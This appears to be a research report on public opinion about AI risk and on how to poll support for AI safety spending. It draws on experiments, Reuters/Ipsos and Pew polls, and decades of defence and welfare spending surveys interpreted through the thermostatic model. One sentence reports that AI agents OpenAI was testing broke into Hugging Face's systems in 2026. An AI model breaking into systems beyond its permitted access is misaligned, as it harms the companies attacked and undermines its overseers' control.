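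The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a 0.31-point rise on a ten-point scale, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and it stayed higher than concern about catastrophe in every group. Reading about extinction therefore seems to add a little worry rather than shift it from one danger to another. A campaign about extinction might raise support for funding safety research without lowering support for funding work on bias, but none of the 19 outcomes measured support for spending. The closest was support for AI governance and policies.

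Longer reading can have a larger effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes people's views. Any effect was small. To check that one sitting could change views at all, the researchers gave a separate group of 97 people excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. This group's views shifted substantially. The questions covered loss of human control, replacement of workers, whether safety testing works, and AI's overall effect on society.

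A frightening article may convince readers both that AI is dangerous and that nobody can make it safe. Someone who believes both has little reason to support funding for safety research. Researchers who measure only fear would miss this effect, but they could detect it by also asking whether people think more money would reduce the danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents to find which had the most potential to mobilize people. Messages about AI's risks to jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The researchers explain this by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers remote from their own experience. These explanations are plausible, but the test only ranked the themes and did not show which one was right.

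These results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because someone can come to think extinction is a little more likely and still do nothing about it. The message that best moves people to act may not raise support for safety spending. A parent worried about chatbots may want age limits, and a worker worried about automation may want retraining money or rules on layoffs. Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). None of this shows that concern about jobs increases support for AI safety research.

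### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of much greater exposure than a few headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after.

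The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. This was a move of only one step among the seven ranges respondents could choose from. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

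| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers changed most, which suggests that arguments about extinction could have more effect on the general public than on people who follow the subject. But there were only 15 newcomers, and they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. The audience's starting median of 50 percent was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement could hardly rise.

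The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an argument and knew what the speaker hoped for, though the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees were self-selected and may have felt social pressure. They didn't survey anyone again later, so the change may have been brief. They also didn't ask about money, and respondents can agree that something is a global priority without having to give anything up for it.

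### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news about those calls, according to The Straits Times.

The share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. With 1,277 respondents in September, and assuming a similar number in August, the difference would have to be about 3.8 points to be statistically significant. If opinion hadn't changed, a gap of at least 3 points would still appear about one time in eight. To detect a real 3-point change reliably, the pollsters would need about 4,100 people in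 each poll. Weighting the responses raises all three figures.

In another Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of respondents who feared losing control of AI stayed near 62 percent from August 2025 to October 2026, despite the breach and the calls for a slowdown. That share wouldn't show whether people who were already worried became more worried, but it should have risen if the summer's events had frightened many people who weren't worried before.

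Comparing different polls before and after the events is even less reliable. In mid-October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57 percent said bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Almost everyone in that poll picked a side, while half of the September respondents weren't sure or didn't answer. Comparing the 57 percent with September's 39 percent therefore suggests an 18-point rise in negative views, but comparing it with the 78 percent who were negative among September respondents who took a side suggests a 21-point fall.

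In the October poll, 73 percent of people rated AI hacking secure computer systems as a high risk, the most for any danger and well above the 33 percent for human extinction. Concern about such attacks predates the summer's breach by AI agents, so it would be easy to give the breach too much credit for this result. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Americans put the chance of AI-assisted cyberattacks affecting large numbers of people within ten years at 66 percent on average, among the highest for 13 possible AI problems.

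Opinion has moved more clearly over years than over weeks. Roser reports that in Pew's November 2021 survey, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one (52 to 9 percent). Pew described AI differently in 2021, which may explain a little of the change, but not a shift that large. The breach can't have caused the shift either, because it happened after the June survey.

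Rethink Priorities tracked worry about AI in April and June 2023, in summer 2024 and in early 2025, when it surveyed about 5,600 Americans. A random person from the early 2025 survey had a 59 percent chance of being more worried than a random person from the April 2023 survey. This is a modest rise, since 50 percent would mean no change. Compared with summer 2024, the chance was only 51 percent. Most people still worried about AI "only a little bit" or "not at all". Rethink Priorities expected that a major AI event could raise worry, but its published tracking ends more than a year before the breach.

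The best available baseline for measuring the breach's effect on attitudes is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two-wave survey, whose second wave ended on 19 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, so respondents answered before the public could have known who was responsible. If Annenberg repeats the questions, it will have two readings from before the news and one from after, all from a randomly recruited panel.

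Later polls also mix views on AI with views of the president. In November, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 56 percent of registered voters disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI and 26 percent approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax, so some of those who disapprove may want more caution. Others presumably disapprove of most of what he does. Polls that track views of AI spending should therefore report results by party, because a change in Trump's popularity could otherwise look like a change in demand for safety.

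The incidents of 2026 have so far had at most a small measurable effect on fear of AI. The news may have had a larger effect on how much attention people pay to the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Searches indicate interest in a topic, but not necessarily a change of opinion about it.

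### Measuring a shift in spending preferences

As of mid-November 2026, no study appears to have measured whether threat or news changes how people would divide money between AI safety and AI capability. Zhang and Dafoe came closest with their statement on investing in military AI, but it named no sum and they included no matching statement on safety. Data for Progress's questions on lobbying involved money, but they were about trust in Congress and companies rather than danger from AI.

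One other experiment, described in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, did ask people to prioritize limited resources. In January 2023, 1,000 Americans stated how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill a city of a million people. Participants then weighed reducing extinction risks against other uses of limited resources. The study covered extinction from any cause, not just AI, but its last step could be adapted to AI budgets.

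A sound test would use random assignment and change one thing at a time. Four groups would be enough to separate both threats from salience:

| Group reads | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| An article unrelated to AI | | |
| A neutral article on what AI systems do | Unrelated article | The effect of thinking about AI |
| The neutral article plus a true account of AI causing harm | Neutral article | The effect of the threat from AI |
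| The neutral article plus true evidence of China's progress | Neutral article | The effect of the rival's lead |

The articles should be equally long, and none should recommend a policy. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalism message combined news about China with advice to invest, so even a large effect would have been hard to interpret. After reading, participants would divide $100 among safety, capability and service for existing customers, and say whether each should get more, less or about the same money as now. Researchers who repeat this last question for years will have to allow for the thermostatic model, in which people may stop asking for more safety spending once it has risen.

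The war-risks message had a small effect, moving the average answer by about a sixth of a standard deviation. If answers to the $100 question have a standard deviation of $25, as in the earlier invented example, an effect of that size would move the average by about $4. Researchers would need about 560 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and more if they corrected for multiple comparisons.

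Researchers should also check that participants are paying attention before they read an article, not afterwards. Hou and colleagues removed participants who failed a reading test on their assigned articles, which excluded 3 of the 100 people who read about catastrophe but 38 of the 200 who read one of the other texts. When exclusion rates differ that much, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, and random assignment loses much of its value.

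The researchers should ask the same people the $100 question again four to six weeks later, without showing them the article again. None of the experiments described here included such a follow-up. If a $4 effect shrank to $2, about 2,300 people in each group, or more than 9,000 in total, would have to return to give the same chance of detecting it. That is expensive, but an effect that vanishes within a month is weak evidence of what the public would want from a budget that lasts for years.

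An experiment of this kind can't show how a real incident changes attitudes, because people hear about real incidents many times and talk about them with friends. To measure that change, pollsters need a survey that is already running when the news breaks. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated survey that measures support for AI development every day. With 100 respondents a day, a pollster could compare the week before an incident with the week after and detect changes of more than about 5 points.

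The same study found that people more willing to take risks are more supportive of AI development. If cautious people are more likely to answer a survey on AI during an alarming week, support would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Interviewing the same people before and after the incident avoids this problem. The pollster could add the $100 question to such a panel before the next incident.

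## How defence and welfare spending polls work and what they found

Pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about government spending for more than fifty years, longer than any poll has asked about AI. Researchers can compare the answers with actual budgets to see whether opinion changes when spending does. The two main sources are the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC conducts at the University of Chicago, and Gallup's polls on defence.

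### The two series

Since 1973 the GSS has asked people whether the country spends "too much money", "too little money, or about the right amount" on each of a list of national problems. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) gives the results for 11 subjects over the whole period and for 23 since 2010. Each subject's net score is the percentage who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much". In 2018, 71.6 percent said the country spent too little on health and 7.1 percent said too much, for a net score of +64.5.

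The question warns people that nobody can solve these problems cheaply, but it doesn't mention taxes or make anyone choose between subjects. Unsurprisingly, people ask for more spending on most of them. In 2018, 19 of the 23 subjects had positive net scores, while 53.2 percent of respondents thought their federal income tax was too high and 2.5 percent thought it was too low.

Gallup first asked its defence question in 1969. Gallup's *Americans' Views on U.S. Defense Spending and U.S. Defense Strength (Trends)* reproduces the wording, which is close to the GSS version but covers only "national defense and military purposes". Gallup also reports the share of people with no opinion, which was 12 percent in the early 1980s. The GSS percentages exclude these people, so they are a little higher.

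Both questions measure preferences relative to current spending, so the answers are hard to compare across decades. About 30 percent of Americans told the GSS in 1978 that the country spent too little on defence, and about 31 percent said so in 2018, but the two groups were judging very different budgets.

### Defence opinion from 1978 to 1984

The largest swing in either series came around 1980. The GSS figures below are from Smith and Son. The last column averages their net scores for five social programmes: health, education, the environment, big cities and welfare.

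| Year | Too little on defence | Too much on defence | Net score, defence | Average net score, five social programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 29.8% | 22.9% | +6.9 | +22.4 |
| 1980 | 60.9% | 12.0% | +48.9 | +21.7 |
| 1982 | 31.2% | 31.6% | −0.4 | +27.7 |
| 1983 | 25.5% | 34.3% | −8.8 | +31.8 |
| 1984 | 17.8% | 39.1% | −21.3 | +37.5 |

Smith and Son print the 1982 defence score as +0.4, but their own percentages make it −0.4.

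The share who wanted more defence spending doubled in two years, then fell below its starting point within another four. Gallup's *Military and National Defense* shows the same reversal. In January 1981, 51 percent said the country spent too little on defence, but in November 1982 only 16 percent did. The share who said "too much" rose from 15 to 41 percent.

Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan a few weeks before the 1980 GSS, which probably explains much of the rise. The obvious explanation for the fall is growth in the defence budget, and Gallup links the fall to the military build-up that Ronald Reagan began after his inauguration in January 1981. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995), which covers 1977 to 1991, reports that defence appropriations, the money Congress sets aside for a fiscal year, grew fastest in 1981 and 1982. The 1981 fiscal year began in October 1980, under Jimmy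 Carter, so the build-up wasn't entirely Reagan's.

### The thermostatic model

Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, built a general model from this kind of pattern. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and stops once the room is warm enough. In the thermostatic model, the public calls for more spending when the budget is below the level it prefers, and the call weakens as the budget rises. The relative preference R is the gap between the preferred level P* and the actual level P:

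R = P* − P

Suppose the typical person wants a defence budget of $400 billion and the government spends $350 billion. The gap is $50 billion, and many people will tell a pollster that the country spends too little. If Congress adds $30 billion, the gap shrinks to $20 billion and fewer people will say so, even though nobody has changed their mind about the right budget. If a foreign threat then raises the preferred budget to $430 billion, the gap returns to $50 billion.

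Nobody asks people for P* in dollars, so a researcher has to stand in for it with outside conditions that should move it. That gives an equation one can estimate:

R = a + b₁ × (threat or other outside conditions) + b₂ × (spending)

The model predicts that b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative. Wlezien estimated it in year-to-year changes, because he expected a preference to stay where it was until something moved it. He measured R with the GSS net score, filling two missing years from other polls. For threat he used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. For spending he used the percentage growth in defence appropriations after inflation. His result was:

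change in net score = 11.53 + 0.66 × (change in dislike this year) + 0.60 × (change in dislike last year) − 2.70 × (growth in appropriations)

In one step with invented inputs, the net score for defence starts at +10, net dislike of the Soviet Union rises by 10 points after a year without change, and Congress raises appropriations by 8 percent. The score changes by 11.53 + 6.6 − 21.6, or about −3.5, and ends near +6.5, because the extra spending more than offsets the effect of the greater dislike. If Congress had frozen the budget instead, the score would have risen by about 18 points, to +28.

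The net score fell by 49.3 points between 1980 and 1982. Under the equation, if dislike of the Soviet Union had held steady, appropriations would have had to grow by about 27 percent over those two years to produce the whole fall. That figure is calculated from the equation, not taken from the budget.

The equation accounts for 84 percent of the variation in the yearly changes, but a close fit is easier to get with four coefficients and only 15 years of data. The estimate for spending is more stable than the small sample suggests. It shrank only to −2.46 when Wlezien dropped 1981 and 1982, the years of fastest growth, and to −2.26 when he added three earlier years.

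The public responded much less to spending on social programmes than to defence spending. When Wlezien matched opinion on each of the five programmes with that programme's own appropriations, he found no reliable response except for welfare. When he used total appropriations for all five, a 1 percent rise lowered the net score of each by 0.18 points. A 10 percent rise in that total would therefore lower net support for each programme by about 2 points, while the same rise in the defence budget would lower net support for defence spending by 27. Wlezien suggests that the public hears about defence budgets in some detail but gets only a general impression of social spending, for example that Reagan was cutting it. In his data, people at all levels of education responded to defence budgets, but better-educated people responded more than others to social budgets.

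The constants in Wlezien's equations imply that public demand for more defence spending would grow by 11.5 points a year even if the threat and the defence budget stayed the same. To hold demand steady, appropriations would have to rise each year by about 4.3 percent after inflation for defence and about 8.1 percent for social programmes. Both rates exceed the economy's average growth at the time. Wlezien mentions that people may want more public services as they get richer, but he didn't test this. The 8.1 percent figure could easily be several points off because it is the ratio of two small, uncertain numbers.

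### Whether people know enough to respond

The main objection to the model is that most people don't know what the government spends. Someone whose estimate of the defence budget is off by more than $200 billion can hardly subtract it from their ideal figure. Wlezien agrees that assuming individuals have specific preferred levels of spending "would border on the absurd".

He replies that people need to know much less than that for the model to work. Some people want more defence spending than others, and a few of them will switch from "too little" to "about right" when they hear that the budget has gone up a lot. They don't need to know the total. Their guesses may be wildly wrong, but if the errors stay about the same from year to year, they cancel out when a researcher looks at changes.

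People have to hear about a spending change before they can respond to it. Wlezien found that opinion responded to appropriations and not separately to outlays, the money that agencies later pay out. Few people experience an appropriation directly, so they have to learn about it from the news. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien examined news content and a set of questions in American election surveys from 1980 to 1992, and concluded that the media help individuals adjust their preferences to policy. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Stuart Soroka described the large body of research on public ignorance as "partly correct", but argued that preferences in the aggregate often still respond sensibly to policy.

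The model fits poorly on issues that get little news coverage, as this reply would predict. Wlezien found no reliable response for foreign aid, space exploration or crime. Foreign aid may have become an exception. Gallup found in 2026 that 31 percent of Americans thought the country spent too little on it, compared with at most 10 percent in seven polls from 2001 to 2009. This looks like a thermostatic response to the Trump administration's deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025. But in the GSS, the share who said "too little" had already doubled, from 7.2 percent in 2014 to 15.3 percent in 2018.

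Researchers have also disagreed about defence. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett concluded in 1992 that the public did not adjust its preferences in response to military spending. Wlezien attributes the disagreement to timing. Most of the public's reaction to a new budget appears in polls within a couple of months of the decision, but Hartley and Russett averaged all the polls in a calendar year, mixing opinions from before and after the decision. They also left out appropriations for the coming fiscal year. Later work found that public opinion in five democracies responded to recent changes in defence spending much as the thermostat model predicts.

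Party loyalty is a more serious rival explanation. Swift observed in *1 in 3 Americans Say U.S. Spends Too Little on Defense* that more Americans had answered "too little" than "too much" in Gallup's polls only around a change from a Democratic to a Republican president. People may believe a candidate who says the military is weak, and then believe him as president when he says he has fixed it. The share of Republicans who thought defence spending was about right was 23 percent in 2016, under Barack Obama, and reached 72 percent during Donald Trump's first term. Trump had also raised the defence budget, so the increase fits both explanations.

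Polls from around September 11, 2001 show how easy it is to credit a change in opinion to the wrong cause. The GSS net score for defence rose from −0.2 in 2000 to +12.8 in 2002, and Smith and Son place the rise in the aftermath of the attacks. But there was no GSS in 2001, so it can't show whether the rise came before or after them. In Gallup's polls, the share saying the country spent too little on defence rose from 31 percent in May 2000 to 41 percent in February 2001, seven months before the attacks, and fell to 33 percent by February 2002.

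Wlezien reports that the response to appropriations in his data did not simply reflect the president's party. But his data end in 1991, and the parties have since moved further apart on defence. In Gallup's February 2017 poll, 62 percent of Republicans and 15 percent of Democrats said the country spent too little on it. A sharp rise in defence spending under a Democratic president would be a better test of whether people respond to spending or to the president's party than any of the Republican build-ups, because party loyalty would give Republicans no reason to be satisfied by it.

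### Guns and butter

Economists and political scientists call the trade-off between military and social spending "guns versus butter". The table of GSS results seems to show the public making this trade-off. Between 1980 and 1984, support for defence spending fell by 70 points, while average support for the five social programmes rose by 16.

Two things could produce this pattern. People may want less welfare spending when they want more defence spending. Or they may treat the two separately while the government raises one budget and cuts the other, in which case the thermostatic response to each budget would be enough to move the two scores in opposite directions. In the early 1980s defence appropriations were rising quickly and Reagan was cutting social programmes, so some of the pattern must come from the budgets.

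To test for a real trade-off, Wlezien isolated the change in defence support that came from changing dislike of the Soviet Union and checked whether it predicted support for social programmes. When a greater threat raised net support for defence by 10 points, net support for each social programme fell by about 1 point. To test the reverse, he used changes in people's optimism about the economy, which raises support for social spending, and found no effect on support for defence. He concluded that support for defence spending affects support for social spending but not the other way round, and that the public puts defence first.

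The evidence for half of that conclusion is poor. His estimate of the effect of social preferences on defence is −0.10, the same as the estimate in the other direction, but its standard error is 0.86, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to +1.6. His data are too imprecise to show whether there is a trade-off in this direction.

Even the effect Wlezien did find is small, and just before the build-up, support for more defence spending rose sharply while support for social spending barely fell. Between 1978 and 1980 the net score for defence jumped by 42 points, while the average for the five social programmes fell by less than 1. His estimate implies that the social average would have fallen by about 4 points if the whole jump in defence came from fear of the Soviet Union. Something else, such as changing views of the economy, may have hidden the effect.

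The reverse also happened from 2014 to 2018, when the average score for the same five programmes rose by 14 points and the defence score barely changed. Smith and Son write that support rose for all 23 subjects in those years, but in their figures defence fell from +3.0 to +2.2. People wanted more social spending and about the same defence budget, so they weren't trading one for the other. They may not have considered a trade-off, since no question in the GSS list asks people to give up one item for another.

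### What happens when the question names a cost

In a February 2026 poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that only 28 percent of Americans wanted to increase total federal spending, while 43 percent wanted to decrease it and 16 percent wanted to keep it the same. Yet when asked about individual areas without having to choose between them, 69 percent wanted to spend more on Social Security, 67 percent on Medicare, 64 percent on aid to the poor and 52 percent on the environment. More people also wanted to increase defence spending than to cut it.

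Meeting these wishes would require raising taxes or borrowing. Draeger (2026), in *Americans Want Lower Taxes, Higher Government Spending*, concludes from the same poll that Americans don't support matching tax increases unless corporations and billionaires pay them. This exception means that many respondents want somebody else to pay for the extra spending.

The result on defence changed when a question included dollar amounts. In July 2026, YouGov asked whether people favoured raising the defence department's budget from $891 billion in 2026 to $1.14 trillion in 2027. Thirty percent were in favour and 55 percent against. Sixty-five percent of Republicans were in favour, compared with 11 percent of Democrats.

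The price alone cannot be assumed to explain the reversal. The increase was 28 percent in a single year, about $730 for every American, and someone who had wanted a modest rise in February could reasonably have refused this one in July. The war with Iran had also become a grievance, and 60 percent of those polled in July thought the country was spending too much on it. Only a split-ballot experiment that gave the dollar figures to some respondents and not others could separate these influences.

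The July question also didn't mention a tax rise, a cut to another programme or new debt to pay for the increase. To find out whether people would give up other things for more defence spending, a pollster would have to describe the same increase to three random groups, telling one that it would be funded by income tax, another by cuts to Social Security or Medicaid, and the third by borrowing. The differences in support between the groups would show which way of paying people object to, and how much.

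### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The wording of the subject can matter as much as the price. In 1984 the GSS began asking random parts of its sample about the same subjects in different words. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith 2006) covers two decades of these experiments, but the best-known result is from the first year. Of the people asked about "welfare", 24.6 percent said the country spent too little on it, compared with 64.0 percent of those asked about "assistance to the poor" and 69.3 percent of those asked about "caring for the poor". In 1985 the figures were 19.3 percent for welfare and 64.7 percent for assistance to the poor.

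These figures are from Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, which also includes polls by other organizations going back to 1968. Across all of them, support for helping the poor averaged 39 points higher than support for welfare. The gap has lasted, and was nearly 50 points in 2018.

The same experiments cover other subjects. Each row of the table shows the share of Americans who said "too little" in 2018 under two descriptions, using Smith and Son's figures.

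| Subject | One wording | Other wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Assistance to the poor, 73.2% | Welfare, 23.6% | 49.6 |
| Cities | Solving the problems of the big cities, 54.7% | Assistance to big cities, 21.7% | 33.0 |
| Crime | Halting the rising crime rate, 69.3% | Law enforcement, 54.0% | 15.3 |
| Black Americans | Improving the condition of Blacks, 56.9% | Assistance to Blacks, 48.5% | 8.4 |
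| Drugs | Dealing with drug addiction, 70.7% | Drug rehabilitation, 65.6% | 5.1 |

Smith and Son attribute several of these gaps to a preference for wording that suggests results. "Halting" crime suggests success, whereas "law enforcement" only names an activity. This can't explain the largest gap, because "assistance to the poor" doesn't suggest results any more than "welfare" does.

Smith found little support for the common explanation that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" get different answers because white Americans associate "welfare" with Black people. Views on race correlated with views on welfare, but they correlated just as strongly with views on assistance to the poor, so they can't account for the difference.

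Smith prefers the explanation that "welfare" makes people think of waste, fraud and bureaucracy. In 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high were more likely to oppose spending on welfare, but not spending on the poor. He found this link with welfare in four of the six surveys he checked, but it was absent in the 1985 survey. Food stamps, another named programme with a reputation for abuse, were about as unpopular as welfare. None of Smith's surveys asked about waste directly, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

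Question wording can affect answers about defence spending even when the programme's name stays the same. In February 2018, Gallup asked half of its sample the usual question and asked the other half whether the country should spend more, about the same or less. In the first half, 33 percent said "too little" and 34 percent said "too much". In the second half, 45 percent said "more" and 22 percent said "less". The public was therefore about evenly divided under the first wording but favoured an increase by 23 points under the second. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points between the halves on either answer.

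The two questions are logically nearly the same, but people can criticise current spending as "too much" without proposing to cut the military, as they do when they answer "less". Some may be reluctant to propose a cut even if they think the budget is bloated.

Question wording affects the measured level of support for spending more than it affects changes over time. Between 1990 and 1994, as politicians of both parties attacked the welfare system, the share who said "too little" fell by 11 points for welfare and 9 points for assistance to the poor. Between 2014 and 2018, the net score rose by 15.5 points for welfare and 14.5 points for assistance to the poor. In those years, however, the two wordings gave results about 50 points apart on whether Americans wanted to spend more.

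## Deciding what the older polls can tell us about AI

Researchers can copy the methods of the defence and welfare polls, or they can assume that people will respond to spending on AI safety much as they responded to the military build-up of the 1980s. Assuming the same response is much riskier, because defence was a familiar subject with a public budget, regular news about changes in it, a poll question that stayed the same for decades, and rival programmes that drew on the same money. AI has little of this so far.

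### Budgets that people hear about

Congress sets the defence budget in public every year, and the news covers it. Companies do most of the spending on AI and publish little about how they divide it between safety and capability. Even Anthropic has published its safety share for only one week. If people don't hear that safety spending has risen, they have no reason to stop asking for more.

Not knowing how much is spent in total matters less. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that many Americans overestimate how much the country spends on its military, yet Wlezien found that opinion responded to changes in the defence budget. Public opinion could therefore still respond thermostatically to AI spending if people had only a vague idea of the budgets, though the lack of any yearly announcement might prevent this.

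Desouza (2026) analysed federal contracts and found that government spending on AI was rising sharply and remained focused on the Defense Department. Someone who says the government spends too much on AI may therefore be expressing a view about the Pentagon. Many of the contracts presumably buy AI systems for officials to use, which is neither safety nor capability spending.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Opinion may move faster when people can see what is changing, as they can with data centres, although local campaigns may have done as much to increase opposition.

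### How settled opinions on AI are

About a quarter of Americans in Annenberg's summer survey had heard little or nothing about AI. The share was 31 percent overall and 46 percent among independents in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which briefs people on a policy before asking about it. Independents were also the least likely to favour making companies test AI before using it for important decisions, at 63 percent, compared with 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats.

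Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, so it could check how stable their answers were. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres, where 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Even the correlation for how often people said they used AI was only 0.66, so their attitudes were almost as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, and few of them can have been answering at random. None of these questions was about spending, on which people probably have weaker views.

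Opinion on AI in the armed forces is less settled than opinion on defence spending was in the early 1980s, when 12 percent of people in Gallup's polls had no opinion. In the Ronald Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), 47 percent said it was too soon to say whether putting more AI into military systems was a good idea, compared with 49 percent in 2023. The institute offered "too soon to say" as an answer, which would have raised its figure, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

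### When safety helps capability

Congress can't spend the same dollar on both tanks and schools. AI safety and capability compete less directly, because some work serves both and a lab can also expand either one with chips it would otherwise use to serve customers.

Safety work may also make people more willing to accept capable AI. In the Reagan Institute's survey, 27 percent of respondents initially called more military AI a good idea. This rose to 38 percent after they read that it could give the United States an advantage over China, and to 39 percent after they also read about safeguards such as human oversight. Because everyone read about China first, the survey can't show whether the safeguards alone would have raised support. If they would have, more safety spending could increase public demand for capability. Such an effect would have no equivalent in the guns-and-butter comparison,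 because higher pensions don't make people want more tanks.

### AI questions that pollsters have repeated

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes toward digital minds, has one of the longer polling records. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks Americans whether AI systems have minds, whether they deserve moral concern and how threatening they are. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported the 2021 and 2023 waves, and the institute says the only change in method between them was one minor change in wording. The institute ran a third wave in late 2024, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports another in 2025.

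The 2024 wave shows how easily a change in survey method can look like a change in opinion. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared the survey's usual sample, which Ipsos and other firms recruited to match the census, with a sample from the paid-survey site Prolific. The two differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58 percent in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023. In 2024 it was 66 percent in the usual sample and 57 percent on Prolific. If the researchers had switched to Prolific that year, they would have reported a fall instead of a rise.

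Prolific's users were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but differences of this kind explained only about 4 percent of the gap in moral concern for AI, so weighting would not have solved the problem. The usual sample came from survey panels rather than a random draw of the population, so it isn't a perfect benchmark.

The Program for Public Consultation has asked three times about requiring AI systems to pass a test before they can make important decisions, such as who gets a loan. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 81 percent support in March 2024 and 79 percent in summer 2025. The program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports 78 percent in February 2026. The 2024 survey sampled 3,610 registered voters, while the later two sampled all adults.

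Support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell from 81 to 74 percent between the first two waves, then rose to 79 percent in the third. An analyst with only the first two waves would have reported a decline. The reports describe the treaty slightly differently each time, which could explain part of the change.

The briefings make the Maryland answers more thoughtful but less useful for tracking opinion. Respondents in the 2025 wave read about AI's benefits and dangers, then five arguments for mandatory testing and five against. If respondents in each wave read much the same material, the briefing may outweigh what they have learned from the news since the last wave, and a thermostatic response depends on that news.

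Most of the other repeated questions are about concern. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare and points to a question about automation that YouGov asks workers twice a year. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI, and Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked workers whether AI might make their jobs obsolete.

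| Question | Who asked | Comparable waves | About money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry that automation will take one's job | YouGov, in Our World in Data | About 11, January 2021 to January 2026 | No |
| More excited or more concerned about AI | Pew Research Center | 5, December 2022 to June 2026 | No |
| AI minds, moral concern and threat | Sentience Institute | 4, 2021 to 2025 | No |
| How good the United States is at AI | Ronald Reagan Institute | 4, February 2021 to November 2025 | No |
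| Mandatory tests for AI that makes important decisions | Program for Public Consultation | 3, March 2024 to February 2026 | No |
| Concern that AI will make one's job obsolete | Quinnipiac University | 3, May 2023 to March 2026 | No |
| Whether the government regulates AI too much or too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 2, both in 2026 | No |
| Federal and industry funding of AI research | Eom and colleagues | Apparently 2, 2022 and 2025 | Yes, without a sum |
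| Share of companies' AI investment for safety | Just Capital | 2, January and April 2026 | Yes, in brackets |

Reuters/Ipsos and Rethink Priorities have also tracked fear of AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) uses questions about AI's effect on society that NORC asked in August and November 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. None of these series is about spending.

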